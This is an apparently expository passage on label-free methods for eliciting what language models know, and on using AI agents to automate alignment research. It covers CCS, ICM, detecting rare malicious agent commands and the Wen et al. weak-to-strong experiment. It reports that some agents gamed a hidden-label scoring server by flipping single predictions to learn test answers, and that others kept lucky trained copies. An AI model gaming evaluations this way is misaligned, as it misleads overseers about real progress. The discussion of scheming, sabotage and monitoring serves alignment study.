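Burns's plan could still work if a model had only a few truth-like features, because a developer could list them and then choose among them. Farquhar and colleagues disagree that there would be so few. Models can represent very many features, and knowing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps them predict internet text. Each of these sets of beliefs is about as consistent as the truth, so stricter consistency tests would not rule it out.

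Neither side has counted these features in a large model. The experiments show that label-free methods can find a rival feature instead of truth when a prompt makes that feature prominent, but not that hundreds of such features are always present. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to avoid distractions as crude as "Banana". They predict that subtler ones will remain, but call this speculation. They also say it is unclear whether this problem is harder to solve than getting accurate human labels for superhuman models.

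### A broader test in 2026

By 2026, label-free methods such as ICM had done much better on standard tasks. Canavan and colleagues argued that these tasks were too convenient because truth was the most prominent feature, about half of the training examples were true, and every question had an answer the model could give. They built datasets without these advantages and tested a range of methods on them, including some that use easy labels.

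Each method had a pretrained Llama 3.1 model, unlabeled examples of the hard task, and labeled examples of a much easier one, but no information about misleading features or how many of the examples were true. The models judged every statement without first reasoning in writing. Most experiments used the 8-billion-parameter version. The experiment on unanswerable questions used the 70-billion-parameter version, and a test on malicious commands used both.

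| Method | How it works | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Ask the model with no examples, with randomly labeled examples, or with examples it labeled in earlier rounds (bootstrapping) | None |
| Label-free probes | CCS, PCA, or a random direction | None |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Train a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger | Easy |
| Hybrid | Train a probe on the CCS loss for hard examples plus a supervised loss for easy ones | Easy |
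| Ensembles | Combine the scores of 128 or 256 probes | None or easy |
| Ceilings | Prompt or train with correct answers to the hard task | Hard |

ICM was not on the list. Bootstrapping took its place as a cheaper substitute.

The tests gave label-free probes some advantages. The researchers read the activations from the layer where CCS had worked best on ordinary mathematics problems, and they used correct answers to decide which end of each label-free probe meant "true".

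### When something stands out more than truth

The first set of experiments added a competing feature or used data that already had one:

| Task | Competing feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the correct solution to a grade-school mathematics problem | A professor's agreement with one solution | Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points |
| The same | Unusual punctuation in one solution | Most methods stayed within 5 points |
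| The same | Past or future tense in one solution | Most methods stayed within 2 points |
| Judge whether a political statement is factually correct (LIAR) | Political leaning | All methods except PCA ensembles followed political leaning more closely |
| Judge whether an online comment is sexually explicit (Civil Comments) | Toxicity | All label-free and easy-label methods except bootstrapping followed toxicity about as closely or more closely |

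The mathematics results fit the idea that more salient features do more damage. Changing the tense of a solution hardly mattered, but adding one sentence about a professor's opinion did, even though the opinion was random and so contained no information about the answer. It is reasonable for a model to give professors' opinions some weight, since they are usually right about grade-school mathematics. But the deception study is a far harder problem, and there the developer needs the model's own knowledge to outweigh expert opinion.

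One researcher, commenting on the LessWrong post about ICM by Wen and colleagues, said the most important test would be whether such methods still work when an AI knows what people want to hear and believes something else. The case of the professor's opinion is a mild version of that situation.

LIAR is more worrying because the competing feature, political leaning, occurs naturally in the data. Its statements come from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, and their accuracy is unrelated to their political leaning. The verdicts matched a statement's politics when the prompt was about whether it was left-wing. For nearly every method, they still matched its politics better than its accuracy even when the prompt was about whether it was factually correct.

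This failure may arise partly because a model of this size, answering immediately, lacks the knowledge to classify many of the statements as true or false, whereas their politics is often obvious from the wording. Whether or not the model has that knowledge, the developer would get confident verdicts about the statements' politics instead of their truth.

The exceptions offer little help, because a developer without correct labels would not know which method to trust on a new task. PCA ensembles resisted political leaning on LIAR but not toxicity on Civil Comments, and bootstrapping did the reverse.

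### Rare malicious commands

Many safety applications involve looking for something rare. If an AI agent sabotages one task in a hundred, a training set of its work will be 99% harmless. The normalization step in CCS and PCA, which subtracts the average activation, gives these methods a particular reason to struggle with such data.

Suppose truth is one direction in the activations, with true texts at +1 and false texts at −1, and 99% of the claims in the training set are correct. The texts that answer "Yes" to these claims have an average of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1), or 0.98. After subtraction, the correct claims are at 0.02 and the incorrect ones at −1.98. They are as far apart as before, but nearly all the examples are now close to zero. The variance along the truth direction is

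4 × 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.04

compared with 1 in a balanced set. PCA looks for the largest variance, so a feature with a tenth of the variance that truth has in a balanced set would now win. If every claim is correct, subtraction removes truth from the training data completely.

The results support only half of this argument. When all the mathematics solutions in the training set were correct, CCS and PCA did much worse than with balanced data. Training only on incorrect solutions should cause the same trouble, but both methods did at least about as well as with balanced data. Canavan and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it.

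Their more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands. Some sequences came from an AI agent doing its assigned task, and others from an agent that also downloaded and ran dummy malware. Each method had to rank the safe sequences above the malicious ones. Success was measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen safe sequence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen malicious one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

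For example, a method might give two safe sequences safety scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two malicious ones 0.6 and 0.2. The safe sequence has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a safe and a malicious sequence, so the AUROC is 0.75.

| Method and model | Safe share of training set | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-hard probe, 70 billion parameters | Did not use it | 0.87 |
| Easy-to-hard probe, 8 billion parameters | Did not use it | 0.67 |
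| CCS, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 0.75 |
| All other methods, both models | 99% or 100% | 0.75 at most |

On the larger model, the best detector of rare malicious commands was a probe trained only on statements about the sizes of numbers. It was not trained on the unlabeled commands, so the imbalance between malicious and harmless ones could not affect its training. On the smaller model, however, it did worse than CCS with balanced data.

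Even at 0.87, people would still have a lot of work to do. If 100 of 10,000 sequences were malicious, the average malicious sequence would rank as less suspicious than about 1,290 (13%) of the 9,900 safe ones. At 0.75, the figure is about 2,480.

In a blog post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) say that performance was already low with balanced data, partly because of salient features such as answer length. The dataset also had an accidental clue, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones. This clue could have raised or lowered a probe's accuracy, so the exact figures may not carry over to other data.

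### Confidence about questions with no answer

A good method should also separate questions the model can answer from those it can't. If neither the specialists nor the model has enough information to judge the deception study, the method should output a probability near 0.5. CCS discourages this because its confidence term penalizes assigning 0.5 to both a statement and its negation.

Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political claims about what people or governments should do, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and the political claims something in between. The researchers measured this with

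relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μG − μP)²]

where Var(G) and Var(P) are the variances of the scores for mathematics and politics, and μG and μP are their averages. Some invented values show how it works:

| Pattern of scores | Var(G) | Var(P) | μG − μP | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive on mathematics, cautious on politics | 16 | 1 | 0 | 94% |
| Equally decisive on both | 16 | 16 | 0 | 50% |
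| Separates mathematics from politics | 1 | 1 | 8 | 3% |

All the label-free and easy-label methods scored below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. If the two averages are equal, a score of 60% means the mathematics scores are only about 22% more spread out than the political ones.

The methods got these low scores for different reasons. CCS mostly learned to tell mathematics from politics, a distinction that was unhelpful but very easy to find in the mixed dataset. Bootstrapping judged the mathematics well but, according to the blog post, classified every politically liberal answer as correct. A developer who trusted its confidence would have wrongly concluded that the model knew which political answers were correct.

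A probe trained with correct answers, with a target of 0.5 for every political claim, did much better. So the activations contained enough information to tell the two kinds of question apart, but that probe's training targets already distinguished them.

### Ensembles and a hybrid loss

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One was an ensemble, which combines many probes in the hope that at least some track truth, but it is hard to decide how much weight to give each probe.

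One version builds the ensemble by consensus, adding probes one at a time and reversing any probe that disagrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples. This keeps the probes from canceling each other out, but if most of them respond to the same salient feature, they will outvote the ones that track truth.

The other version uses easy labels. It measures each probe's AUROC on the number comparisons and gives it a weight proportional to

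e^((AUROC − 0.5) / 0.1)

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 then gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6. The label-free step supplies the candidates, and the easy labels are used to choose among them. This is close to Burns's earlier proposal to choose using a few bits of information.

The hybrid applies the reasoning for combining signals more directly, by training a single probe to minimize

CCS loss on hard examples + w × supervised loss on easy examples

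where w sets the weight of the easy labels.

Neither remedy was reliable. PCA ensembles helped on LIAR, but on the mixture of mathematics and politics, the version weighted by easy labels did worse on the mathematics than some other methods. The hybrid was not among the exceptions on LIAR or Civil Comments. On the malicious commands, adding the CCS loss seems to have hurt, since the easy labels alone reached 0.87 with the larger model and no other method got past 0.75 with unbalanced data. A published method that normalizes clusters of examples separately did not appreciably reduce the effect of the professor's opinion.

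A likely reason is that the easy labels were unrelated to the features that misled the probe. Statements about numbers have no political leaning and vary little in length, so a probe can classify all of them correctly and still classify by politics or length on the hard task. In the mathematics experiments where a few labels helped greatly, the labeled problems resembled the unlabeled ones. Easy examples in which a professor is sometimes wrong might help in the same way, but the developer would first have to suspect that the probe was following the professor's opinion.

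### Easy labels have the same weakness

The easy-to-hard probe used no consistency loss, but it also tracked political leaning on LIAR and toxicity on Civil Comments, and it was overconfident about political claims. It did best in one important case, detecting rare malicious commands, but only with the larger model. These results count against relying on label-free methods, but they don't support easy labels as a general replacement.

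Theoretical work supports the same conclusion. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of the human-simulator problem. Suppose evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. A training process that does not favor any one of several equally well-performing models may still produce one that simulates the evaluators. If the evaluators make mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, the best-performing model is always a simulator.

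This theorem closely parallels the one about CCS. Consistency does not distinguish truth from other yes-or-no features, and correct labels on easy cases do not distinguish it from features that agree with it on those cases, so something other than the training signal has to favor truth. Real training favors some features over others, and Christiano hoped it would favor truth because truth is simple. The theorem about easy cases does not establish how likely the bad outcome is. It also covers only feedback on what a model does, so it might not apply to methods that inspect the model's internals.

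Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes, which were trained on correct labels, may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. But they also found that the direction separating claims that people of a historical era believed from claims they would have rejected was nearly at right angles to the truth direction, which suggests that the probes were not just measuring plausibility.

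### How far the 2026 results reach

The Llama models in these experiments are small or mid-sized and well behind current systems. They had also only been pretrained, whereas Farquhar's instruction-trained model was harder to distract. A stronger model that reasons before answering would probably be better at judging facts and ignoring politics when asked to. But the features competing with truth would also be subtler, and a superhuman model might represent many that people have no name for.

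Canavan and colleagues tested prompts and probes, but did not fine-tune models on the methods' labels. They also left out weak-to-strong methods and richer forms of consistency than those in CCS and bootstrapping. The results therefore show that the method in the study most similar to ICM followed by fine-tuning failed on LIAR, but not that ICM followed by fine-tuning would fail too. The study also included no model that was trying to interfere with the results, as a scheming model might.

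The researchers acknowledge that some of the datasets are unrealistic. A developer might also be able to fix imbalance fairly simply, by using rough labels from an ordinary prompt to build a more balanced training set. But if those labels followed a prominent feature rather than the truth, the choice of examples would too.

### Popular wrong answers

The same problem appears in reinforcement learning when a model is rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer. Training then favors the most popular answer rather than the most salient feature, and a wrong majority tends to grow. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder questions. The method therefore gets worse as questions get harder, even though hard questions are the reason to use it.

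The rewards can look accurate while this happens. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem. Two give 12, one gives the correct answer of 15, and the other seven all give different wrong answers. Training rewards only the two attempts that gave 12, because that is the most common answer. Seven of the ten rewards are still right, since the seven other wrong answers correctly get no reward. *TRUER* (2026) describes this "lucky hit" effect, and notes that a model's own assessment of its solutions may not correct a wrong majority answer if the assessment shares the same errors.

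*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a newer method that detects when correct answers are disappearing from the vote and is meant to intervene before a wrong majority takes over. According to the survey, such safeguards reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers. In tests for *When Self-Belief Misleads*, several methods for choosing which problems to label gave better results when the model trained on the labeled problems alone than when unlabeled ones were added. Adding only the unlabeled problems with the most trustworthy answers worked better still.

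*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) gives a more hopeful account of when majority votes can replace checked answers, by looking at a whole batch of problems instead of one at a time. On this view, if wrong votes on different problems push the model in unrelated directions, they can largely cancel out, and training still moves the model in the right direction. Errors that come from a salient feature, such as trust in large samples, would not cancel, however big the batch, because they have a shared component.

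### Failures without a warning

Canavan and colleagues could see that a probe was following politics because they had the correct answers. Developers who use label-free methods because they lack those answers could miss such a problem, a danger the paper calls silent failure. In its example, a developer uses a label-free method to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. The method might do well on mathematics benchmarks but miss the crimes, and no one would find out until serious harm occurred.

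The developer also wouldn't see the problem in the method's own measure of success. The probe that sorts studies by sample size has a CCS loss of zero, and its outputs stay the same when the developer rewords the question.

The developer can detect some failures without labels, because the tests with "Banana" and Alice don't require correct answers. The developer can add a random opinion to each study and check whether the verdicts follow it. If they do, the method is unreliable. This works only for features that someone thinks to test, and Canavan and colleagues are most concerned about features that people cannot detect.

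Tools that describe a model's internal state might extend the list. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a label-free way to describe activations in words. If the description of the model's activations during a verdict on the deception study mentioned sample size but not leaked test prompts, the developer would have a reason to doubt the verdict. The description could also be wrong, and checking it raises the same problem.

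Probes can also be trained on cases where truth conflicts with another known feature. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe on elementary facts together with answers that conflict with the model's instructions, and it did better than older probes on role-playing models. They tested it only on questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to lie, so the result shows that a probe can recover knowledge the model would normally share.

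For the deception study, the most dangerous rival to the truth is probably the specialists' shared idea of what good research looks like. The model learned that idea from thousands of papers and reviews during pretraining, so a developer can't randomize it the way they can randomize a professor's opinion in a prompt.

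## Can label-free signals help automate alignment research?

Label-free signals could help automate alignment research in two ways. AI agents could try to invent better label-free methods, while developers score the results on questions with known answers. Developers could also use such methods to supervise the agents, including on work where nobody knows the answer, such as judging the deception study. Agents have become very good at inventing methods, but hardly anyone has tested whether those methods can supervise research that people can't grade.

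### Which parts of alignment research have a score

In January 2026, Leike argued in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers had learned to measure progress in many areas of alignment, which makes those areas suitable for automation. PGR measures progress on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and unsupervised elicitation. For models close to release, an auditing agent tries to provoke bad behavior and a separate model judges the result. In other areas, Leike suggested writing a list of grading criteria, letting agents optimize for it, and revising it until they can no longer exploit it.

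Researchers can use PGR to measure unsupervised elicitation only because they have labels that they withhold from training. One reader replied to Leike that anyone can compute PGR, but that it probably doesn't reflect the hard part of the problem.

Leike said that hard fuzzy tasks had gone much less well. Anthropic's scalable oversight research had focused on them for a good part of 2025 without much progress, and the team didn't really know why. Its best guess was that the fuzzy tasks it has labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques couldn't help. If so, the test tasks are part of the problem, because researchers need labels to score a method, and the fuzzy tasks that have them may be the wrong ones to learn from.

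Leike didn't think this had to hold up automation. Decisions that depend on taste, such as which experiment is worth running, took up only a very small fraction of his team's research time. Agents with poor taste could also try many things, filter the findings, and replicate the most interesting ones. His emphasis had changed since 2023, when he wanted OpenAI's team to concentrate on automating these judgments.

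The plan's target is also modest, since developers need only an agent that is as good as people at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. Leike expects alignment specialists to be able to understand such an agent's work because it is in their own field. The agent would then work out how to align superintelligence. On this view, people can still grade most of the agent's work when they hand alignment research over to it, and label-free supervision becomes essential only later.

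### Nine agents and a hidden answer key

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen et al., April 2026) gave one of these measurable problems to AI agents. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to raise the PGR of a small student model, Qwen3-4B-Base, taught by an even smaller model, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. Each agent worked in its own isolated environment but could post findings to a shared forum, copy the other agents' code, and send predictions to a server that returned a PGR score.

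The researchers built three tasks, each with a choice between two answers:

| Task | Source of training data and the ordinary test | Source of the harder or less familiar test |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two chat responses is better? | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME competitions, 2024 and 2025 |
| Is this program correct? | Easier TACO problems | Harder TACO problems |

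The agents did their research on the chat task. The researchers used mathematics and coding only to test whether the methods transferred, because agents had found too many ways to solve those tasks without using the teacher's labels or the student's knowledge.

For comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing approaches: training the student on all the weak labels, training it only on the labels the teacher was confident about, unsupervised elicitation based on the student's own initial answers, and training the student to write critiques that would help the teacher judge. Their best PGR on the chat task was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000.

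In the human baseline, unsupervised elicitation on its own recovered at most 23% of the gap, whereas ICM had closed nearly all of it on several standard tasks. The comparison isn't exact, because the elicitation method was different, the student was much smaller, and Wen and colleagues had worked to make the tasks hard to solve by shortcuts. Still, it is a reason not to assume that ICM's results are typical.

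Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. When the researchers left these suggestions out, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though Anthropic reports that they still reached almost three times the human baseline.

### Joining CCS with weak labels

Wen and colleagues explain five of the agents' methods, with scores from 0.62 to 0.93. The method that scored 0.97 is not among them. The best of the five combines weak labels with two label-free signals: a CCS probe and a check that the student's preference survives when two responses swap places. It has six steps:

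1. **Find a direction.** Show the student each pair of responses in both orders and fit a CCS probe at every layer of the network. Keep the layer with the lowest loss.
2. **Decide which end means "better".** CCS can't tell, so choose whichever end agrees with the weak teacher on most examples.
3. **Weight the examples.** If the probe and the teacher agree about an example, its weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, its weight is the lower confidence multiplied by a small number.
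4. **Train on the weak labels.** Draw examples according to their weights, include both orders, and train the student on the teacher's labels for one pass.
5. **Refine for consistency.** Make a small random change to some of the student's parameters, and separately make the opposite change. Score both versions on 200 unlabeled examples and move the student toward the one with the better score. Repeat this many times.
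6. **Combine the results.** Run the whole procedure from 16 random starting points. Average each student's answers over the two orders, discard the most extreme predictions, and average the rest.

Suppose that in the third step the probe's confidence is 0.9, the teacher's is 0.7, and the small number is 0.1. An example they agree on gets a weight of 0.9. An example they disagree on gets a weight of 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, so the student will rarely see it.

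The score in the fifth step uses no labels. Let p be the probability that response A is better when A comes first, and q the probability that response B is better when B comes first. The score is the average over the examples of

(1 − |p − (1 − q)|) × |2p − 1|

The left part measures consistency and the right part measures confidence. If A is in fact better, the score treats four possible students as follows:

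| Student's behavior | p | q | Consistency | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A, correctly | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Prefers B, wrongly | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Prefers whichever comes first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Has no preference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The refinement can therefore correct a student's bias toward whichever response comes first, but it can't distinguish a correct preference from a reversed one. The weak labels have to steer the student's preferences in roughly the right direction beforehand. In this method, they both fix the sign of the probe and serve as the training labels.

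A developer could try the same method on the 100 studies, which include 20 large, flawed ones that specialists call sound. If the probe detects the flaws, its labels for those 20 differ from the specialists' labels, and the third step nearly removes them from training. The student might then classify them using what it learned from the other 80. But if CCS finds a probe for sample size instead of soundness, the probe's labels for the 20 match the specialists', and the third step keeps them at full weight.

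The score of 0.93 is for the whole combination, so it doesn't show how much either label-free signal added. Another of the five methods scored 0.68 without using a consistency signal. It trains the student first on the half of the labels that the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate. This method is similar to one of the approaches the researchers had tuned by hand, which scored no more than 0.23. Much of the agents' advantage may therefore have come from persistent tuning rather than label-free supervision.

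### Correcting the teacher's labels

A second combination, which scored 0.78, treats each weak label as a noisy measurement. Before any training, the agent's program has the student compare each pair of responses in both orders, using several differently worded prompts. It records the student's average preference and how much that preference varies. It uses these figures and the teacher's confidence to estimate how often the teacher is wrong on each kind of example. It then combines the student's preference with the teacher's label using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

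Suppose the student gives a 70% chance that response A is better, and the teacher prefers B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on such examples, whichever response is better, the odds in favor of A become

(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 1.56

or a probability of about 61%, so the new label overrules the teacher. If the teacher is right 80% of the time, the probability of A falls to about 37%, and the teacher's label stands. The student trains on these corrected probabilities. The program then uses the trained student to estimate the teacher's errors again, and repeats the cycle once more.

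The program uses stability across prompts as one of the clues to how far to trust the teacher's label. Unlike the method based on CCS, it doesn't reward the student for being consistent, so it avoids directly training away contradictions that might warn of an error. But it still relies on the assumption that a stable opinion is more likely to be correct, which fails when the student and the teacher share a stable mistake.

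### What the agents learned from the score

The agents never had the correct labels in their own environments, but the server used those labels to calculate every PGR score. An agent could therefore try an idea, see from the score whether it made the student more accurate, and keep or drop it. The search for methods relied on correct labels throughout, even though the resulting methods train a student without them. A developer can't repeat that search on disputed alignment studies, because no correct labels are available for scoring.

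With unlimited submissions, the agents could also learn the answers to the test questions. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions, the teacher's accuracy is 60% and the ceiling is 80%. Changing one prediction from wrong to right raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and PGR by 0.1 / 20, or 0.005. An agent can therefore find the correct answer to a question by changing only that prediction and watching the score. Some agents did this for the five test questions they were least sure about. Others trained many copies of a student, kept the one that happened to score highest, and used it to train the next generation.

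Limiting the number of submissions prevented these tricks only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents budgeted their attempts more carefully and used the same tricks. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of them, and they recommend testing the agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

One disqualified trick was itself a label-free signal. On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student pick that answer. Other researchers use the same signal in what they call training without labels, rewarding models for agreeing with the majority.

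The disqualification makes sense because Wen and colleagues wanted to know how to draw out a strong model's knowledge using a weak supervisor, and counting answers neither draws out that knowledge nor uses a weak supervisor. It would also fail on the deception study if most people made the same mistake, and nobody could predict that failure from a good score on the mathematics task. The harder test questions didn't expose methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data, because those methods did well on them too.

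### Transfer to new tasks and a larger model

Results on new tasks are better evidence than the score of 0.97, because the agents hadn't optimized their methods for those tasks. Wen and colleagues moved two methods from chat to mathematics and coding. They could adjust numerical settings but not add or remove parts. The agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where it doubled the best human-tuned result. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. It depended heavily on the student's initial answers, which were much less accurate for code.

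The researchers then tried the posterior-label method, which is based on Bayes' rule, on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within random variation. Anthropic's summary describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but the detailed report identifies the method as the one that had scored 0.78.

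The problem was in the label-free part of the method, where the model's own preferences between responses were too weak to correct the labels and so added little to the human data. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited these preferences badly. They asked the model to answer immediately with a single letter and didn't try letting it reason first. Still, the small-scale success clearly depended on a property of the student that the larger model didn't show under the same treatment.

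These results are encouraging for combining weak labels with label-free signals, although the evidence comes mainly from one pair of small models. They don't support label-free training as the main method. Every method Wen and colleagues explain uses the teacher's labels, and the one they tried at production scale did not clearly help.

### How far measurement reaches

Agents can also make progress on measurable problems other than raising PGR. In the broadest test, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents work on ten failures such as deception and sycophancy. For all ten, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In another experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The agent raised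 the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

The title of the paper version limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, and Chen and colleagues say the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Someone has to recognize a failure and build a benchmark for it before an agent can work on it in this way.

Researchers are also trying to measure some skills that seem fuzzy. *TasteVal* (2026) tests experimental taste, the ability to choose informative experiments. The model under test describes experiments in general terms, and a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The agent is not told whether its instructions come from a person or a model. This setup separates taste from programming ability. But every task has scoring code, so the test measures taste by whether it leads to better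 results on problems with a score. Deciding what the deception study implies about a future model is a different skill, and nobody can write scoring code for it yet.

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts research into three categories by how people evaluate it. In the easiest, they only need to check whether a number went up. In normal science, they must judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they can keep correcting their judgments using experiments and mathematics. Conceptual research lacks those corrections, so people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right. Raising PGR belongs to the easiest category, and much alignment research is normal science. Judging the deception study starts as normal science but ends with a conceptual question, because part of the verdict concerns models that don't exist yet.

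Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that developers can automate the empirical work first, then use it to improve how they evaluate the rest. The April experiment fits this plan well, because agents don't need to be good judges of conceptual research to discover a better way of training one.

### The step to problems nobody can grade

Wen and colleagues make a stronger version of this claim, that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let developers extend automated research to problems whose outcomes nobody can grade. According to Anthropic, if agents working on a measurable problem found a much better supervision method that worked across many fields, developers could use it to train agents to evaluate work that is harder to measure. For example, they could apply it to Claude's ability to scope research projects.

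For the deception study, people would act as the weak teacher by giving their best verdicts on many pieces of research. The developer would then use one of the agents' methods to train a stronger model on those verdicts, perhaps with a CCS probe to filter out doubtful ones. The resulting model would judge the study and might also supply the training signal for other agents.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers lack a way to measure how well training on an easier task (the "training proxy") carries over to the work they really care about (the "true task"). For example, a developer might train agents to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping they will become good at designing new experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agents may only learn to predict flawed tests. The developer can't measure how well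 the training carried over, because that would require judging the new experiments.

The same objection applies to a method with a high PGR. Wen and colleagues had the correct answers for coding, so they could tell that one of their methods made coding worse. If that method also made a model worse at scoping research projects, no score would show it. The model would still give confident judgments, and after training for consistency, it would probably give the same ones when asked twice.

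The claim could still be true. A method that works on dozens of unrelated tasks, including some with difficult judgments, would be more likely to work on a new task than one that works on three. Carlsmith describes how to collect such evidence in physics. Researchers would train a model on the easiest problems, test it on the next level, and use the result to estimate how it will do on a third level that people can't judge. The estimate depends on the third level resembling the second in the ways that matter. For conceptual alignment research, people may have few second-level problems with trustworthy answers.

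Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of test tasks. One is work that experts can judge but non-experts can't, with non-experts acting as the weak supervisors. The other is research completed after the model's pretraining data ended, so the answers exist but the model wasn't trained on them. Researchers could run the agents' methods on either kind of task and calculate performance gap recovered (PGR) as usual. Good results on these tasks would be much more relevant to the deception study than the results on chat preferences.

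### Errors that survive review

The wider argument in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* is about a chain of agents in which each generation helps research the safety of the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model isn't scheming. If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy that model and use it in the next round. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first generation isn't scheming and that nobody is sabotaging the research. They argue that the assessment could still be convincing but badly wrong, because of systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice.

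Human research has such errors too, but they expect agents to produce ones that are harder to catch. Some would be mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is being tested. Agents can also produce far more research than people have time to review. Eventually, they may define their own measures of alignment. People designed PGR, and other people can argue about its flaws, but if an agent designs its successor, an unnoticed flaw will affect all the research that later agents optimize against it.

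Research tasks that seem well defined also have this problem. An agent that tests a model for dangerous behavior has to decide which behaviors to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret a borderline result. Optimizing PGR also involves such choices, but the ones that make the student less accurate lower the score, because it is measured against hidden labels.

Even correct papers can add up to a wrong assessment. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but that all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. To put invented numbers on it, suppose the developer starts at even odds, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, so the probability of scheming is about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance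 that the shared theory is wrong, and that in this case the papers show nothing. The probability is then

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%, some fifty times higher. The developer could make this mistake without misjudging any single paper.

A consistency check wouldn't reveal this error, since ten papers that share an assumption will tend to agree. The check would catch a mismatch between the overall probability implied by an agent's estimates for the separate papers and the one in its summary. But an agent that treats the papers as independent throughout would give consistent figures and still reach 0.1%, so someone has to ask about the shared theory to find the error.

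Bowkis and colleagues see generalization and scalable oversight as the leading ways to train agents to do alignment research, and find open problems in both. Label-free training doesn't avoid those problems, because it also has to generalize to judgments that nobody can score, and it adds no independent evidence about whether a shared assumption is true.

### Agents that make the same mistakes

A commenter on Leike's January essay raised a related objection. The commenter argued that science is trustworthy more because different groups make different mistakes and criticize one another than because individual researchers have excellent judgment. If one model or a few closely related models do most of the research, the field loses this protection. The errors would also be hard to isolate, because an agent makes small, fuzzy judgments throughout its work, even when writing code or choosing what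 to plot.

Leike agreed that this was something to worry about. He expected a period in which agents would do more and more of the research while people still evaluated the important results. During this time, people could notice the shared errors and change the agents' instructions to avoid them. He also thought most of the small judgments don't matter much. He argued that agents don't need to generalize far beyond people to reach human level, because developers can collect training data from working alignment researchers. The automated researcher would then have to work out how to go much further.

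The reply is reasonable for research that specialists can still evaluate. It is weaker for errors that specialists share with the agents, because the specialists wouldn't notice them. The commenter also doubted that specialists would be able to evaluate the research for long. An agent that produces many papers' worth of work in a week may develop a sense of what is promising that it can't explain to people. Developers would then have to either follow judgments they can't check or give up much of the agent's productivity.

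Existing models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar errors. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

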